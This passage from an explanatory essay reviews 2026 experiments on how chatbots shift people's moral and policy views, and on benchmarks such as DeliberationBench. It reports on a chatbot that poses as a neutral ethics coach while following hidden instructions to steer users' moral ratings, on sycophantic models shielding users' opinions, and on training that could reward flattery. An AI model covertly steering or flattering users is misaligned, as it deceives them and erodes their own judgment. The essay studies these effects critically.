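The opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic, with average similarity scores of 0.745 and 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents' opinions opened with the same phrase. Agents with longer memory files didn't write more distinctive opinions. Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and people who completed one may have had more definite views, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But opinions from agents that users ran outside the platform, presumably with a wider range of models, were just as alike, at 0.747. Some of the agreement among agents may therefore come from how language models tend to write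 about a subject rather than anything their users share.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing the group statement, and none did best at both representing the agents and proposing something specific. The platform's own method was the most representative, but its statements had little detail. A statement that stays close to every opinion tends to become generic, which gives some support to the worry about optimizing for agreement. Language models judged the statements using the agents' profiles and opinions, and the users themselves did not take part in the judging.

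Users can correct their agents, but of 91 people whose agents on the platform had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. Satisfied users would also leave their opinions alone, so the low number of revisions doesn't show how often the agents were wrong. A correction could mean that the agent had misunderstood the user or that the user had changed their mind, perhaps after reading the winning statement, and the platform has no way to distinguish the two. If the user had changed their mind, the agent's prediction may have been right until the discussion it contributed to changed the user's view.

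Low and colleagues leave open whether the platform changes what its users think. They cite an earlier definition under which an agent represents someone faithfully if it reaches the collective outcome that the person would have reached by taking part. That outcome could depend on which statements Ana read and in what order, so anyone testing her agent against the definition would first have to specify both.

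## Chatbots as partners in moral thinking

A Habermolt agent can submit an opinion on a question its user has never considered. People who take a moral question to an ordinary chatbot do consider it, but the chatbot supplies some of the ideas they reason with. In 2026, several research groups measured people's moral views before and after they talked to a chatbot or read its arguments. Most of the groups assigned the AI a side to argue, but in the experiment closest to Ana's situation, the researchers told it not to take one.

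### A thinking partner that recommends nothing

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for strangers facing three real dilemmas taken from Reddit. Each dilemma set personal interests against obligations to other people. In one, a man has to choose between taking a better-paid job in another city and staying in a city that he and his partner both like. After each piece of advice, participants filled in part of a standard questionnaire about what matters to them.

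Only the second dilemma involved AI. Fifty people read a fixed text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma. The other 150 talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers gave all three models the same instructions to help the person reason without recommending anything or promoting any value. Every conversation opened with the same question about what was worth weighing.

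The questionnaire produces a score for personal focus, which is the average importance of personal values, such as achievement and independence, minus the average importance of social ones, such as tradition and concern for others. People rate each item from 1 to 6. The researchers then calculated

effect = (change in the chatbot group) − (change in the fixed-text group)

Right after the conversation, the shift towards personal values was 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. That is 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, roughly the same as in earlier experiments designed to change people's values. Most of the shift came from people giving more importance to their own success and status, while their ratings of concern for others changed little.

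After the third dilemma, which involved no AI, the effect was between −0.06 and 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. About a third of the decrease came from the fixed-text group also moving towards personal values, and the rest came from the chatbot groups moving back.

This is good evidence that a chatbot can influence what people prioritise without recommending anything. It is less clear which part of the conversation had this effect, because the conversations took nearly four minutes longer than reading the text and, unlike the text, could bring up considerations that were not in the dilemma. Rahman and colleagues did not score which option people recommended, so we don't know whether anyone became more likely to tell the man to take the job.

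The advice people wrote did show traces of the conversation. It resembled their own chatbot's messages more than messages the same model had sent someone else about the same dilemma. But different people's advice did not become more alike, so a researcher looking only for that would have missed the shift in their values.

Ana's question about giving away a tenth of her income also sets personal values against social ones. Suppose 300 of a thousand people like her would endorse giving on an ordinary day, but only 240 would do so right after a conversation that brought their own ambitions to mind. A forecast of 0.24 would be correct if the system asked them at the end of the conversation but not if it asked the next day, even though people could answer honestly both times.

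### A chatbot with a hidden aim

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instructed a chatbot to steer people's moral judgments in a particular direction without telling them. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. After rating each of four acts, participants discussed it with the chatbot for five minutes. After rating each of the other four, they chatted about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated each act again after the chat, and 47 of them rated all eight once more about two weeks later.

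The chatbot's instructions described it as a neutral ethics coach but also told it to raise ratings that started below 5 and lower those that started above 5, without revealing this aim. If a rating started at exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. It could ask about the pressure the manager was under if the person had condemned him, or about the people he had harmed if the person saw little wrong.

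| What the conversation was for | First rating | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the judgment more lenient (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Making the judgment stricter (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

These figures are hard to interpret because the first rating decided which way the chatbot would push. Suppose a student usually rates the manager at about 6, but her answers vary from day to day and today she says 8. Her next answer will probably be lower even if nobody talks to her, because 8 was unusually high for her. Similarly, an unusually low answer tends to be followed by a higher one. This effect is called regression to the mean. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and many of them would have moved that way by chance alone.

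The last row of the table does not correct for this, because it combines high and low first ratings, whose movements towards the middle would largely cancel out. Teng and colleagues therefore split the unrelated-chat scenarios by first rating. Neither the high nor the low ratings changed detectably over the five-minute chat, while the ratings that the chatbot had targeted did. This is good evidence that movement towards the middle does not explain the immediate effect.

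The evidence for an effect two weeks later is weaker. Over those two weeks, high ratings in the unrelated-chat scenarios fell, as regression to the mean would predict, while ratings the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But they compared the first rating with the second and the second with the third. A better test of a lasting effect would compare the first with the third, using acts that people initially rated equally severe. For example, if ratings went from 7.5 to 7.1 after unrelated chats and from 7.5 to 6.8 after the chatbot's persuasion, the lasting effect would be the 0.3-point difference between the final ratings, not the full 0.7-point drop.

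The shift towards strictness was larger, at about 1.5 points after two weeks, so regression to the mean is less likely to explain all of it, but that figure comes from only 26 people. The researchers could have avoided the problem by randomly choosing which direction to argue in each conversation, so that some people with high ratings heard arguments for going higher.

The unrelated chats also limit the comparison with Rahman and colleagues. Talking about pets didn't change moral judgments, but an undirected conversation about the manager might have.

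### Models that argue from a moral theory

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues built two versions of GPT-4o and randomly assigned people to talk to one of them. One version reasoned from deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. The other reasoned from utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on everyone's wellbeing. In the first experiment, 124 people answered 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with their assigned chatbot, answering each one again after discussing it. Two weeks after that, they answered all 20 alone again.

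In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce a larger benefit, so the two theories disagree about it. In the other ten, the benefit is too small, and both theories reject the act. Let c be the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the theories conflict, and a the share they reject when the theories agree. The usual formulas are

utilitarian inclination U = a − c

deontological inclination D = c / (1 − U)

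Someone who rejects nine of ten acts when the theories agree and five of ten when they conflict has U = 0.4 and D = 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. U measures how much a larger benefit changes the person's answers, and D measures how often they reject harm when the benefit has not determined their answer. Because these are separate measures, a person can score high on both.

The two groups were randomly assigned and gave similar answers at the start, so regression to the mean can't explain the later differences between them. Immediately after the discussions, people who had talked to the deontological chatbot were 0.90 standard deviations higher on deontological inclination than the other group, and people who had talked to the utilitarian chatbot were 0.98 higher on utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later the gaps were still substantial, at 0.53 and 0.73, and Lyu and colleagues infer that people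 had internalised the arguments. They describe the decay as slight, though the gaps had shrunk by about 40 and 25 percent.

But people answered the same 20 dilemmas every time, so some may have remembered the conclusions they reached with the chatbot without adopting the principle behind them. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether the influence carried over to new questions. After the dilemmas, participants gave their views on 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not been asked to discuss, including mandatory vaccination and legal euthanasia. A control group answered everything without a chatbot.

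The deontological chatbot again strengthened people's deontological inclinations, which in turn made them less willing to vote for any of the 11 policies. The policies ranged from abortion rights to the death penalty, so the shift was not toward the political left or right. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who worry more about doing wrong prefer to leave existing rules alone. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect.

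This evidence is weaker than the evidence about the dilemmas. It comes from a mediation analysis, which combines the chatbot's effect on a person's inclination with the association between that inclination and policy views. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but not the inclinations, so other differences between people could explain part of that association. They also measured policy views in the same session, so it is unclear how long any change lasted.

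### Why one shift faded and another lasted

The effect Rahman and colleagues found disappeared within a task of about six minutes, while much of the effect in Lyu and colleagues' experiment remained after two weeks. An obvious difference is that Lyu's chatbots argued for one theory through 20 discussions, whereas Rahman's thinking partners had no assigned view and held only one conversation.

But the researchers also asked different questions afterwards. Lyu and colleagues, like Teng and colleagues, returned to the cases that people had discussed. Rahman and colleagues let time pass and also moved on to a new dilemma. If they had asked about the job offer again, the people who had discussed it might still have leaned towards personal ambition. Ana would discuss the pledge with her chatbot and then decide about the pledge, so a shift that disappears when the subject changes could still affect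 her decision.

A lasting shift is also harder to detect. In the example above, asking people again the next day would show that the forecast of 0.24 was wrong, because 300 in a thousand would by then endorse giving. If the conversation's effect lasted, 240 would still endorse giving two weeks later, and the forecast would look like a correct prediction of a settled view. To detect the shift in that case, an auditor would need a comparison group that had not talked to the chatbot.

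### Which way a model leans

A chatbot that isn't told to take a side may still have one. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK speak aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The study split 616 participants into four groups. For two groups, the researchers told the model to hold one of those positions. For a third, they gave it no position. The fourth was a control group, whose members recorded their own views without talking to an AI.

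| Position given to the model | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 towards "not far enough" |
| Feminism has gone too far | 0.38 towards "too far" |
| None | 0.37 towards "not far enough" |

The model moved people's opinions about as far when it had no position to defend as when it defended the view that feminism has gone too far. Sycophancy doesn't seem to explain this, although the researchers coded 98 percent of the undirected conversations as sycophantic, meaning that the model protected the user's opinion from any real challenge. If sycophancy had caused the shift, people on both sides should have become surer of what they already thought. Instead, opinions moved in one direction, and they moved further among people who initially disagreed.

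Frantzi and colleagues found no overall link between sycophancy and opinion change, but so few conversations were free of sycophancy that the researchers could easily have missed a link.

The model also addressed the reasons of 83 percent of the users who disagreed when it defended "not far enough", but only 25 percent when it defended "too far", where it hedged or changed the subject more often. Frantzi and colleagues suggest that a model argues better for positions it already leans towards, though they acknowledge that well-developed arguments for "too far" may instead be scarcer. The study covers one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired, and the researchers measured opinions only right after the conversation.

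Of these experiments, only the one by Rahman and colleagues compared models from different companies. All three models moved people towards personal values, by similar amounts. With 50 people per model, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.37 points or more, nearly as large as the effects, so one model may have had a larger effect than another. The shared direction is better established, because each model produced a detectable shift on its own.

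Rahman and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the shift is that commercial models reflect the values of Western, educated and wealthy populations, which put more weight on individual achievement. This is a conjecture, and balanced conversations might also be part of the explanation. All the groups started out giving more weight to social values, so a conversation that gave equal time to social and personal values could have pulled them towards the middle. But the chatbot groups ended slightly on the personal side, so balance would probably not explain the whole shift.

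Either way, several chatbots may be no more independent as thinking partners than as sources of information. If Ana leaned the same way after talking to each of the three, she could reasonably but wrongly take this as a sign that the view was her own.

### Following advice without weighing it

People can change their minds because an argument convinces them, or because an adviser they are willing to follow tells them what to do. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tried to distinguish the two. They call the second response deference, or partial deference when the adviser's word is one reason among others. Their three UK studies used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after finding a buyer who will pay $300.

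In the first study, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale than those who read unselfish advice. Attributing the advice to a philosopher with a doctorate rather than to ChatGPT made no detectable difference, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

In the second study, 490 people asked the AI questions and formed an impression of it before it advised them on the dilemma. It gave half of them sensible answers and the other half useless ones, such as using interpretive dance and potted plants to deal with lazy teammates. People trusted the useless version much less, but its advice changed their answers to the dilemma about as much as the sensible version's advice did.

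This could mean that people ignored the source and judged the reasons. To test this, Landes and colleagues ran a third study, with 663 people, in which the AI always recommended the selfish choice but the reasons varied. Some people read the recommendation with good reasons, some with only a neutral summary of the dilemma, and some with absurd reasons, such as a warning that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated. The recommendation with only a summary moved people 6.9 points towards the selfish choice, and good reasons did not move them detectably further. Absurd reasons moved them 6.9 points the other way.

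Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow advice if it "seems good enough", checking for obvious faults but not weighing the argument. This fits the results, but even the bare recommendation came with a summary that mentioned the $300 offer, the main reason for breaking the promise. The study therefore shows that adding more reasons made little difference, but it doesn't rule out that the reason already given had an effect.

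If people do respond to recommendations this way, Ana might also move towards a forecast just because it sounded plausible. But Landes and colleagues tested recommendations, and people may respond differently to forecasts.

Some people's moral judgments may be easier to change than others'. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) gave 130 people in Japan two versions of the trolley problem. In one, pulling a switch diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the other, saving the five means pushing a man off a footbridge. Participants judged each case, watched a recording of ChatGPT writing an argument against their judgment, and then judged again. Thirty-two percent changed sides in the switch case and 37 percent in the footbridge case.

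The 74 older participants, aged 65 to 83, changed sides somewhat more often than the 56 younger ones (39 versus 23 percent in the switch case, and 41 versus 32 percent in the footbridge case). Across both cases combined, this difference could be due to chance. Older people did change their ratings by a larger amount in the switch case, and those who changed sides in the footbridge case scored lower on nearly every cognitive test. But only 12 percent of the older group had used a chatbot before, compared with 84 percent of the younger group, so unfamiliarity with chatbots may have mattered more than age.

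This study has the same problem as Teng and colleagues' experiment, because a person's first answer determined which argument they saw. Nobody answered twice without seeing a counterargument, so we can't tell how many people would have changed sides anyway. The experimenter also reminded participants of their answer before showing them the case against it, which may have felt like a correction.

In both cases, people who had found the judgment difficult were more likely to change sides, and in the switch case so were those who had felt less confident. Trust in AI and previous chatbot use did not predict who changed. Someone who sets aside a month to think about a pledge probably finds the question difficult, so Ana may be among the people a chatbot's arguments can sway most.

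### What people notice

Teng and colleagues write that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them. They infer this because participants rated the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. They did not ask participants directly whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds. The ratings show that people did not resent the chatbot, but they are weak evidence that nobody noticed the attempt. Someone could notice it and still like the chatbot, and it is not obvious what "convincing" means for a conversation about cats and dogs.

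Larger studies give better evidence that people's impressions of a chatbot don't track how much they have changed. In the experiment on feminism, the model was more than twice as effective for one position as for the other, but people rated its persuasiveness about the same in both cases. They rated sycophantic conversations as more persuasive, although these conversations were not linked to larger shifts. Rahman and colleagues asked people to rate their chatbot's intelligence, likeability, trustworthiness and other qualities. Together, the ratings accounted for only 7.5 percent of the variation in how far people's values moved, a result that could be due to chance.

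A company that wanted to know whether its chatbot was influencing users would therefore have to record their views before and after they used it, and compare them with the views of people who had not. It would learn little about this from satisfaction surveys. Ana could do part of this herself by writing down what she thinks, and why, before she uses the chatbot. She could then see whether her view had changed, but not whether it would have changed anyway.

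### Distortion and moral learning in everyday use

Experiments can show what chatbots are able to do to people's views, but not how often people use them in ways that put their own judgment at risk. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such risks in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They used AI models to rate the conversations, so that nobody had to read users' messages. One of the things they measured was the potential for "value judgment distortion", on a scale with four levels:

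| Rating | What happens in the conversation |
|---|---|
| None | The AI helps the user work out their own values and offers several perspectives |
| Mild | The user sometimes asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps the final say |
| Moderate | The user regularly relies on the AI to decide what is right or wrong |
| Severe | The user systematically hands moral judgment over to the AI |

Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 10,000 to 100,000 severe cases daily. In the moderate and severe cases, users often asked whether they or their partners were in the wrong. The AI gave confident verdicts, for example calling a partner toxic, and users rarely objected. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up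 more often than average. Training a model on such ratings could therefore encourage it to give confident verdicts.

The scale separates distortion from moral learning by whether the AI or the person does the judging. A conversation can change someone's mind completely and still get the lowest rating if the AI helped them work out what they cared about, while one that leaves their opinion unchanged can get a high rating if they asked the AI to settle the matter. This approach rests on the view that people have to discover their values for themselves, and it treats a judgment as distorted if it is not true to the person's own values. Sharma and colleagues give the example of an AI that pressures someone who cares about a forest into putting economic needs first, without the person realising it.

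This is a sensible way to find people who have stopped judging for themselves, but it would miss the influence that Rahman and colleagues measured. Their chatbots offered considerations on both sides and left the decision to the user, which is close to the description of the lowest rating, yet people's priorities still shifted. The chatbot in Teng and colleagues' experiment might also have scored low, since it mostly asked questions and never told anyone what to conclude. Only its hidden instructions showed that it was meant to influence people, and a rater who saw just the conversation would not have known about them.

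The researchers also looked for cases in which the potential had become real. They found signs of this for false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and for actions that people regretted in 0.018 percent, but none for value judgments. They caution that it may still have happened, because their method depends on users saying something revealing in the same conversation, such as that they should have trusted their gut. A person whose values have changed may have no regrets to express, because they would judge the change by their new values, as did the readers who were glad of whichever list they had been given.

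Judging whether Ana's new view is distorted requires knowing which values were hers before the conversation. If she was undecided, there may be no answer. The chatbot could have helped her discover a commitment to giving or helped create one, and the transcript might read the same either way.

### Forecasting a view and shaping it

No system in these studies both predicted what a person would conclude and helped them reach that conclusion. Teng and colleagues came closest, but their chatbot chose its arguments using a rating the person had just given, not a forecast, and tried to move the person away from that rating. Rahman and colleagues' thinking partners shaped people's priorities without predicting anything.

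The results still suggest that a system trained on the answers people give after using it could learn preferences it had helped to create, as with the Habermas Machine. Rahman and colleagues raise a related concern that when a chatbot is used to find out what someone values, the conversation itself may make some values more prominent. They suggest measuring people's values beforehand, or asking again later.

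Predicting individuals would be harder than predicting averages. An average shift of 0.4 points across 50 people could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few moved a lot, and people's opinions of the chatbot were almost no help in identifying who had moved. A system that could also choose its arguments might make up for poor predictions by steering people toward the views it predicted.

An experiment could test for this. Before any conversation, a system would forecast each person's view two weeks later and keep the forecast private. Researchers would then randomly assign each person to talk to a chatbot that had seen the forecast, talk to one that had not, or think about the question alone. Two weeks later, someone unconnected with the chatbot would ask for their view. Because the same system made all the forecasts before the groups were assigned, they should be equally good in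 each group. If they came true more often among people whose chatbot had seen them, the likely reason would be that the chatbot had used the forecast. Comparison with the people who thought alone would show how far the conversations had moved everyone else. It would not show whether the change was for the better, or how it compared with what people conclude after discussing the question with one another.

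## Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

Before-and-after studies can measure how far a chatbot moves people, but judging whether the change is acceptable requires a standard. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) bases its standard on deliberative polls, in which ordinary people study a question and discuss it with one another. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt write in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that an AI system's influence on a user should resemble the influence a deliberative poll on the same topic would have had on that user. If this works, researchers could assess a chatbot's effect on Ana without deciding for themselves whether she ought to give.

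### What a deliberative poll does

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s. Organisers recruit a random sample of the public and ask how strongly each person supports certain proposals, on a scale from 0 to 10. Participants then read balanced briefing papers, discuss the proposals in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another. At the end they answer the survey again. Organisers have run more than 150 of these polls in 50 countries.

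Deliberative polls are meant to find out what the public would think with more time and information. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues define the ideal as a person's "full-consideration" attitude, the one they would hold with unlimited information and reflection. This is close to the view of Ana's fully informed adviser. Luskin and colleagues accept that nobody can ever observe it. A poll can only measure what people think after a few days of deliberation.

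Hewitt and colleagues chose this standard partly because people who disagree about taxes may still agree on a fair way to discuss them. Participants also tend to learn something, and they hear from people they might otherwise never talk to. Kroner Dale and colleagues openly state the assumption behind this choice, which is that opinions in these polls change mainly because of new information, reflection and discussion.

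Conformity probably wasn't the main cause of opinion changes in the 21 deliberative polls that Luskin and colleagues, including Fishkin, studied. If people had mostly been seeking approval, the groups should have become more alike, become more extreme, or drifted towards the views of their male, richer and better-educated members. Across 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue, none of these patterns was strong or routine. But a slanted briefing paper could still mislead every group without producing any of them.

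### The experiment

DeliberationBench uses the results of four American polls with 2,460 participants in total.

| Poll | Participants | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| America in One Room (2019) | 523 | Taxes and benefits |
| America in One Room: Climate and Energy (2021) | 962 | Emission targets and alternative energy |
| America in One Room: Democratic Reform (2022) | 582 | Ranked choice voting and rules for casting a vote |
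| Meta Community Forum (2023) | 393 | How AI chatbots should behave |

Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from these polls and recruited 4,088 Americans online. They randomly assigned each person one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. About three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model for ten minutes on average. The rest, a control group, talked to it about travel. The models discussing policy had no instructions except to keep their names secret. Everyone rated the proposals before and after the conversation.

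About 44 percent of those who discussed a policy topic said the conversation had changed their views. On average, a person's rating moved up or down by 0.94 points on the US policy questions and 1.30 points on the questions about chatbots.

For each proposal, the main test compared the average change after a conversation with the average change in the original poll. These changes were positively correlated for both US policy (p = 0.02) and chatbot policy (p = 0.01). If there were no real association, chance would produce correlations at least this strong in about 2% and 1% of experiments, respectively. Changes after the travel conversations showed no detectable correlation with changes in the polls (p = 0.46 and 0.26). Within the discussion group, the correlation remained when the researchers analyzed people separately by party and by initial opinion.

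These p-values don't tell us how strong the association is. Random error in either set of averages weakens the correlation that researchers can measure:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no noise. If the true correlation were 0.6 and both reliabilities were 0.5, the measured correlation would be only 0.3. Hewitt and colleagues therefore think their estimates are probably too low.

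These results also warrant caution. The 65 proposals provide fewer than 65 separate tests, since three concern the same voting system in congressional, state and local elections. The travel group was only a third the size of the discussion group, so its averages were noisier, which would weaken any correlation with the polls. Directly testing the difference between the two groups' correlations would be more informative than finding that one was significant and the other wasn't.

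The six models influenced people in similar ways, although participants rated GPT-5 well below the others on most qualities. Kroner Dale and colleagues find the similarity encouraging, but we would also see it if all six models had the same slant.

### Opinions that did not come together

People's opinions moved closer together in the polls, with the standard deviation of their ratings falling by 0.13 points. After the chatbot conversations, it rose by 0.11 points for US policy and 0.10 for chatbot policy, though the rise was not clearly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07). The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the conversations (an increase of 0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may flatter users' existing opinions more than a stranger from the other party would, but they didn't test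 this.

Deliberation may not have caused all of the convergence in the polls. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analysed the 2023 Meta forum in all four countries where it took place, using a control group that only answered the survey twice. On a typical question, the variance of opinion fell by 9.3 percent among people who deliberated and by 5.8 percent in the control group. In a similar forum in 2022, it fell by 4.0 percent with deliberation and 6.8 percent without. Answering the same questions again seems to bring people's ratings closer together even without deliberation.

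Convergence isn't necessarily a sign of good deliberation either. Luskin and colleagues point out that people who know little about an issue may all give answers near the middle, and that careful thought could then move them apart. A thousand people who had never considered giving away a tenth of their income might reasonably be more divided about it after a month's thought. That the chatbots didn't make people's views more alike is therefore evidence that they influence people differently from a poll, but not that their influence is worse.

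### What a correlation can miss

A correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It ignores their overall size and even whether they are positive or negative, as these invented figures show:

| Average change in support | Proposal A | Proposal B | Proposal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative poll | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| First chatbot | +0.6 | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| Second chatbot | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

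Both chatbots have a correlation of 1 with the poll, but the first moves people three times as far as the poll does, and the second moves them in the opposite direction on every proposal. Anyone using the benchmark should therefore look at the individual changes as well as the correlation.

A deliberative poll and a chatbot can change people's minds for different reasons and still produce the same average level of support. Suppose 300 of a thousand people support giving a tenth of their income to charity, and 400 do after a deliberative poll. Evidence about what charities achieve might have persuaded 160 people, while 60 former supporters changed their minds after working out what a tenth would cost them. A chatbot could also raise support to 400 by telling 100 people that they seemed too generous to refuse.

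Goyal and colleagues measure some of the individual change that averages hide. For every pair of people, they check whether the one who supported a proposal more strongly before the poll still does afterwards. Their statistic, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. In the 2023 forum it was typically 0.385 for people who only answered the survey twice and 0.327 for those who deliberated, so about 31 percent of pairs swapped without deliberation and about 34 percent with it. Individual answers change so much that a poll can be a reasonable standard for a population but hardly for a single person.

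People's conclusions may also depend on the group they join. In a 2021 poll run with 38 American colleges, Goyal and colleagues used a language model to score 6,232 statements from 116 small groups as opposing a proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). In groups whose average statement was half a point more supportive, opinion rose by about 0.8 points more on the 10-point scale. Even members who said nothing about a proposal tended to move with the discussion. The association was stronger when speakers gave examples to back up their views, but new ideas made no detectable difference.

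This doesn't prove that the statements changed people's minds, because some speakers may already have changed theirs after reading the briefing papers. But if the discussion caused even part of the shift in opinion, Ana might reach one conclusion in a room of enthusiastic givers and another in a room of sceptics. "The influence she would have experienced" in a deliberative poll would then depend on who else was in the room.

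### The poll's own mediators

Deliberative polls have mediators too. People choose which arguments go into the briefing papers and which experts to invite. On the online platform that hosted the Meta forums, an automated moderator gives each speaker up to 45 seconds. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that no process is free of bias and that nobody can write briefing papers from a "view from nowhere".

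Meta collaborated on the 2023 forum, which supplied half the topics in the benchmark, all of them about how chatbots should behave. Meta also makes Llama, one of the models in the experiment. There is no evidence that the company slanted the forum, but it had an interest in both the forum and a model being compared with it. Hewitt and colleagues recommend being especially concerned when a model departs from the polls in a way that benefits its maker. Agreement also deserves a closer look when the model's maker helped run the poll.

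The polls and the chatbots may also share sources. People who write briefing papers read what policy experts publish, and language models are trained on some of the same text. If the experts lean one way on nuclear power, both the papers and the chatbots could move people in that direction. The correlation would then result from the shared sources, and would not show that either had helped people towards views they would hold on full reflection.

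Hewitt and colleagues list other limits. All their data come from the United States, and deliberative polling is based on an ideal from Western liberal democracy that other traditions may not share. Polls also go out of date, and the researchers left out immigration, among other issues, because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll.

### Why the score should not be a training target

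Kroner Dale and colleagues don't want developers to train models to score well on the benchmark. They treat a correlation of zero, and especially a negative one, as a reason to investigate, but they don't claim that a correlation of 1 is ideal. A chatbot might move people in the same direction as a poll by using faulty arguments or presenting only one side. It might also do better than the poll, for instance by giving people accurate information the poll's participants lacked. And people in a different random sample might have changed their minds in different ways, although the researchers have to assume the difference would not be dramatic. They want developers to use the benchmark alongside tests of whether a model improves people's factual beliefs and represents different viewpoints fairly.

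Training a chatbot on the score would make these problems worse, because the chatbot would learn to bring about the result that the poll predicts. If a poll had raised support for giving from 30 to 40 percent, a chatbot trained to match that result would earn the same reward whether it persuaded people with flattery or good evidence. It would lose reward if it told people about a newly discovered fraud and support fell to 20 percent.

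Developers could produce a similar effect without training on the score directly. Kroner Dale and colleagues hope the results will appear in model cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. A company could then use the results to choose which version to release, much as it might keep the version of Ana's system with the lowest average loss.

### Replacing people with simulated users

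Few organisations can afford to test every new model on thousands of people. Kroner Dale and colleagues therefore plan to build simulated users and check them against data from human experiments. Researchers would first test each new model in conversations with the simulated users, and would run a human trial only if the results looked abnormal.

This changes what the benchmark measures. For each proposal, let d be the average change in the deliberative poll, h the change the chatbot would cause in real people, and s the change it causes in simulated ones. The simulator makes an error e, so s = h + e. How closely the simulated changes follow the poll then depends on two terms:

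covariance of s and d = covariance of h and d + covariance of e and d

The benchmark was designed to detect the first term. The second term is positive if the simulator's errors lean towards the poll results, which could happen if it learned from published reports of the polls, or if it makes simulated people respond more reasonably than real people do. A chatbot could then score well even if its effect on real people was unrelated to the poll results.

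Checking the simulator against past experiments helps, but those experiments used older chatbots, and a new one may persuade people in new ways. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, four language models did not predict belief change very well. Models also tend to make similar mistakes, so a simulated user may accept the same bad arguments that the chatbot tends to make.

The rule for starting human trials also makes it hard to detect what the simulator misses. Say researchers run 100 simulated tests, and in ten of them the chatbot would really move people against the direction of the polls. The simulator flags six of those ten, along with nine harmless cases. Human trials then confirm the six problems and clear the other nine. Nobody runs human trials on the remaining 85 cases, so the four problems among them go unrecorded, and the record shows only problems the simulator caught. Researchers could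 estimate how many it misses by running human trials on a random sample of the unflagged cases. But a sample of 17 would contain only 0.8 of the four missed problems on average, so a reliable estimate would take a long time.

Researchers could save more money by simulating the deliberative poll as well. Kroner Dale and colleagues don't propose this, and call for more real polls. *Can LLMs deliberate?* gives a reason to avoid it. Groups of language models produced far fewer perspectives than human groups (6.5 compared with 18.8), and their views moved apart during discussion, whereas human views moved closer together. If researchers simulated both the users and the poll, a high score would mean only that two sets of model predictions agreed.

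### Whether a considered view depends on the prediction

Real people's answers may also not be independent of the system's prediction if the system has already acted on it. R. S. Kim, in *Mental AI* (July 2026), describes a system that infers from someone's writing that they are anxious. It asks about their anxiety and suggests things to avoid, and the person later reports feeling anxious. That report would match the prediction whether the system was right from the start, made the person anxious, or taught them to use the word "anxiety" for feelings they would otherwise have described differently.

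Kim distinguishes external measures from reflexive ones. Loan repayment is external. A bank's rating may make default more likely, but repayment doesn't depend on whether the borrower accepts the rating. Self-reported anxiety is reflexive, because people partly interpret their feelings as they report them. Many measures fall between the two. Even a secret inference can change someone's report if the system acts on it, as with Ana's reading list.

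Acting on a prediction can also make it look wrong, as when a patient who was predicted to need hospital care stays out of hospital because of follow-up care. In the essay *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?*, Kim gives the example of a system that correctly predicts that someone will withdraw from other people, then helps them stay sociable.

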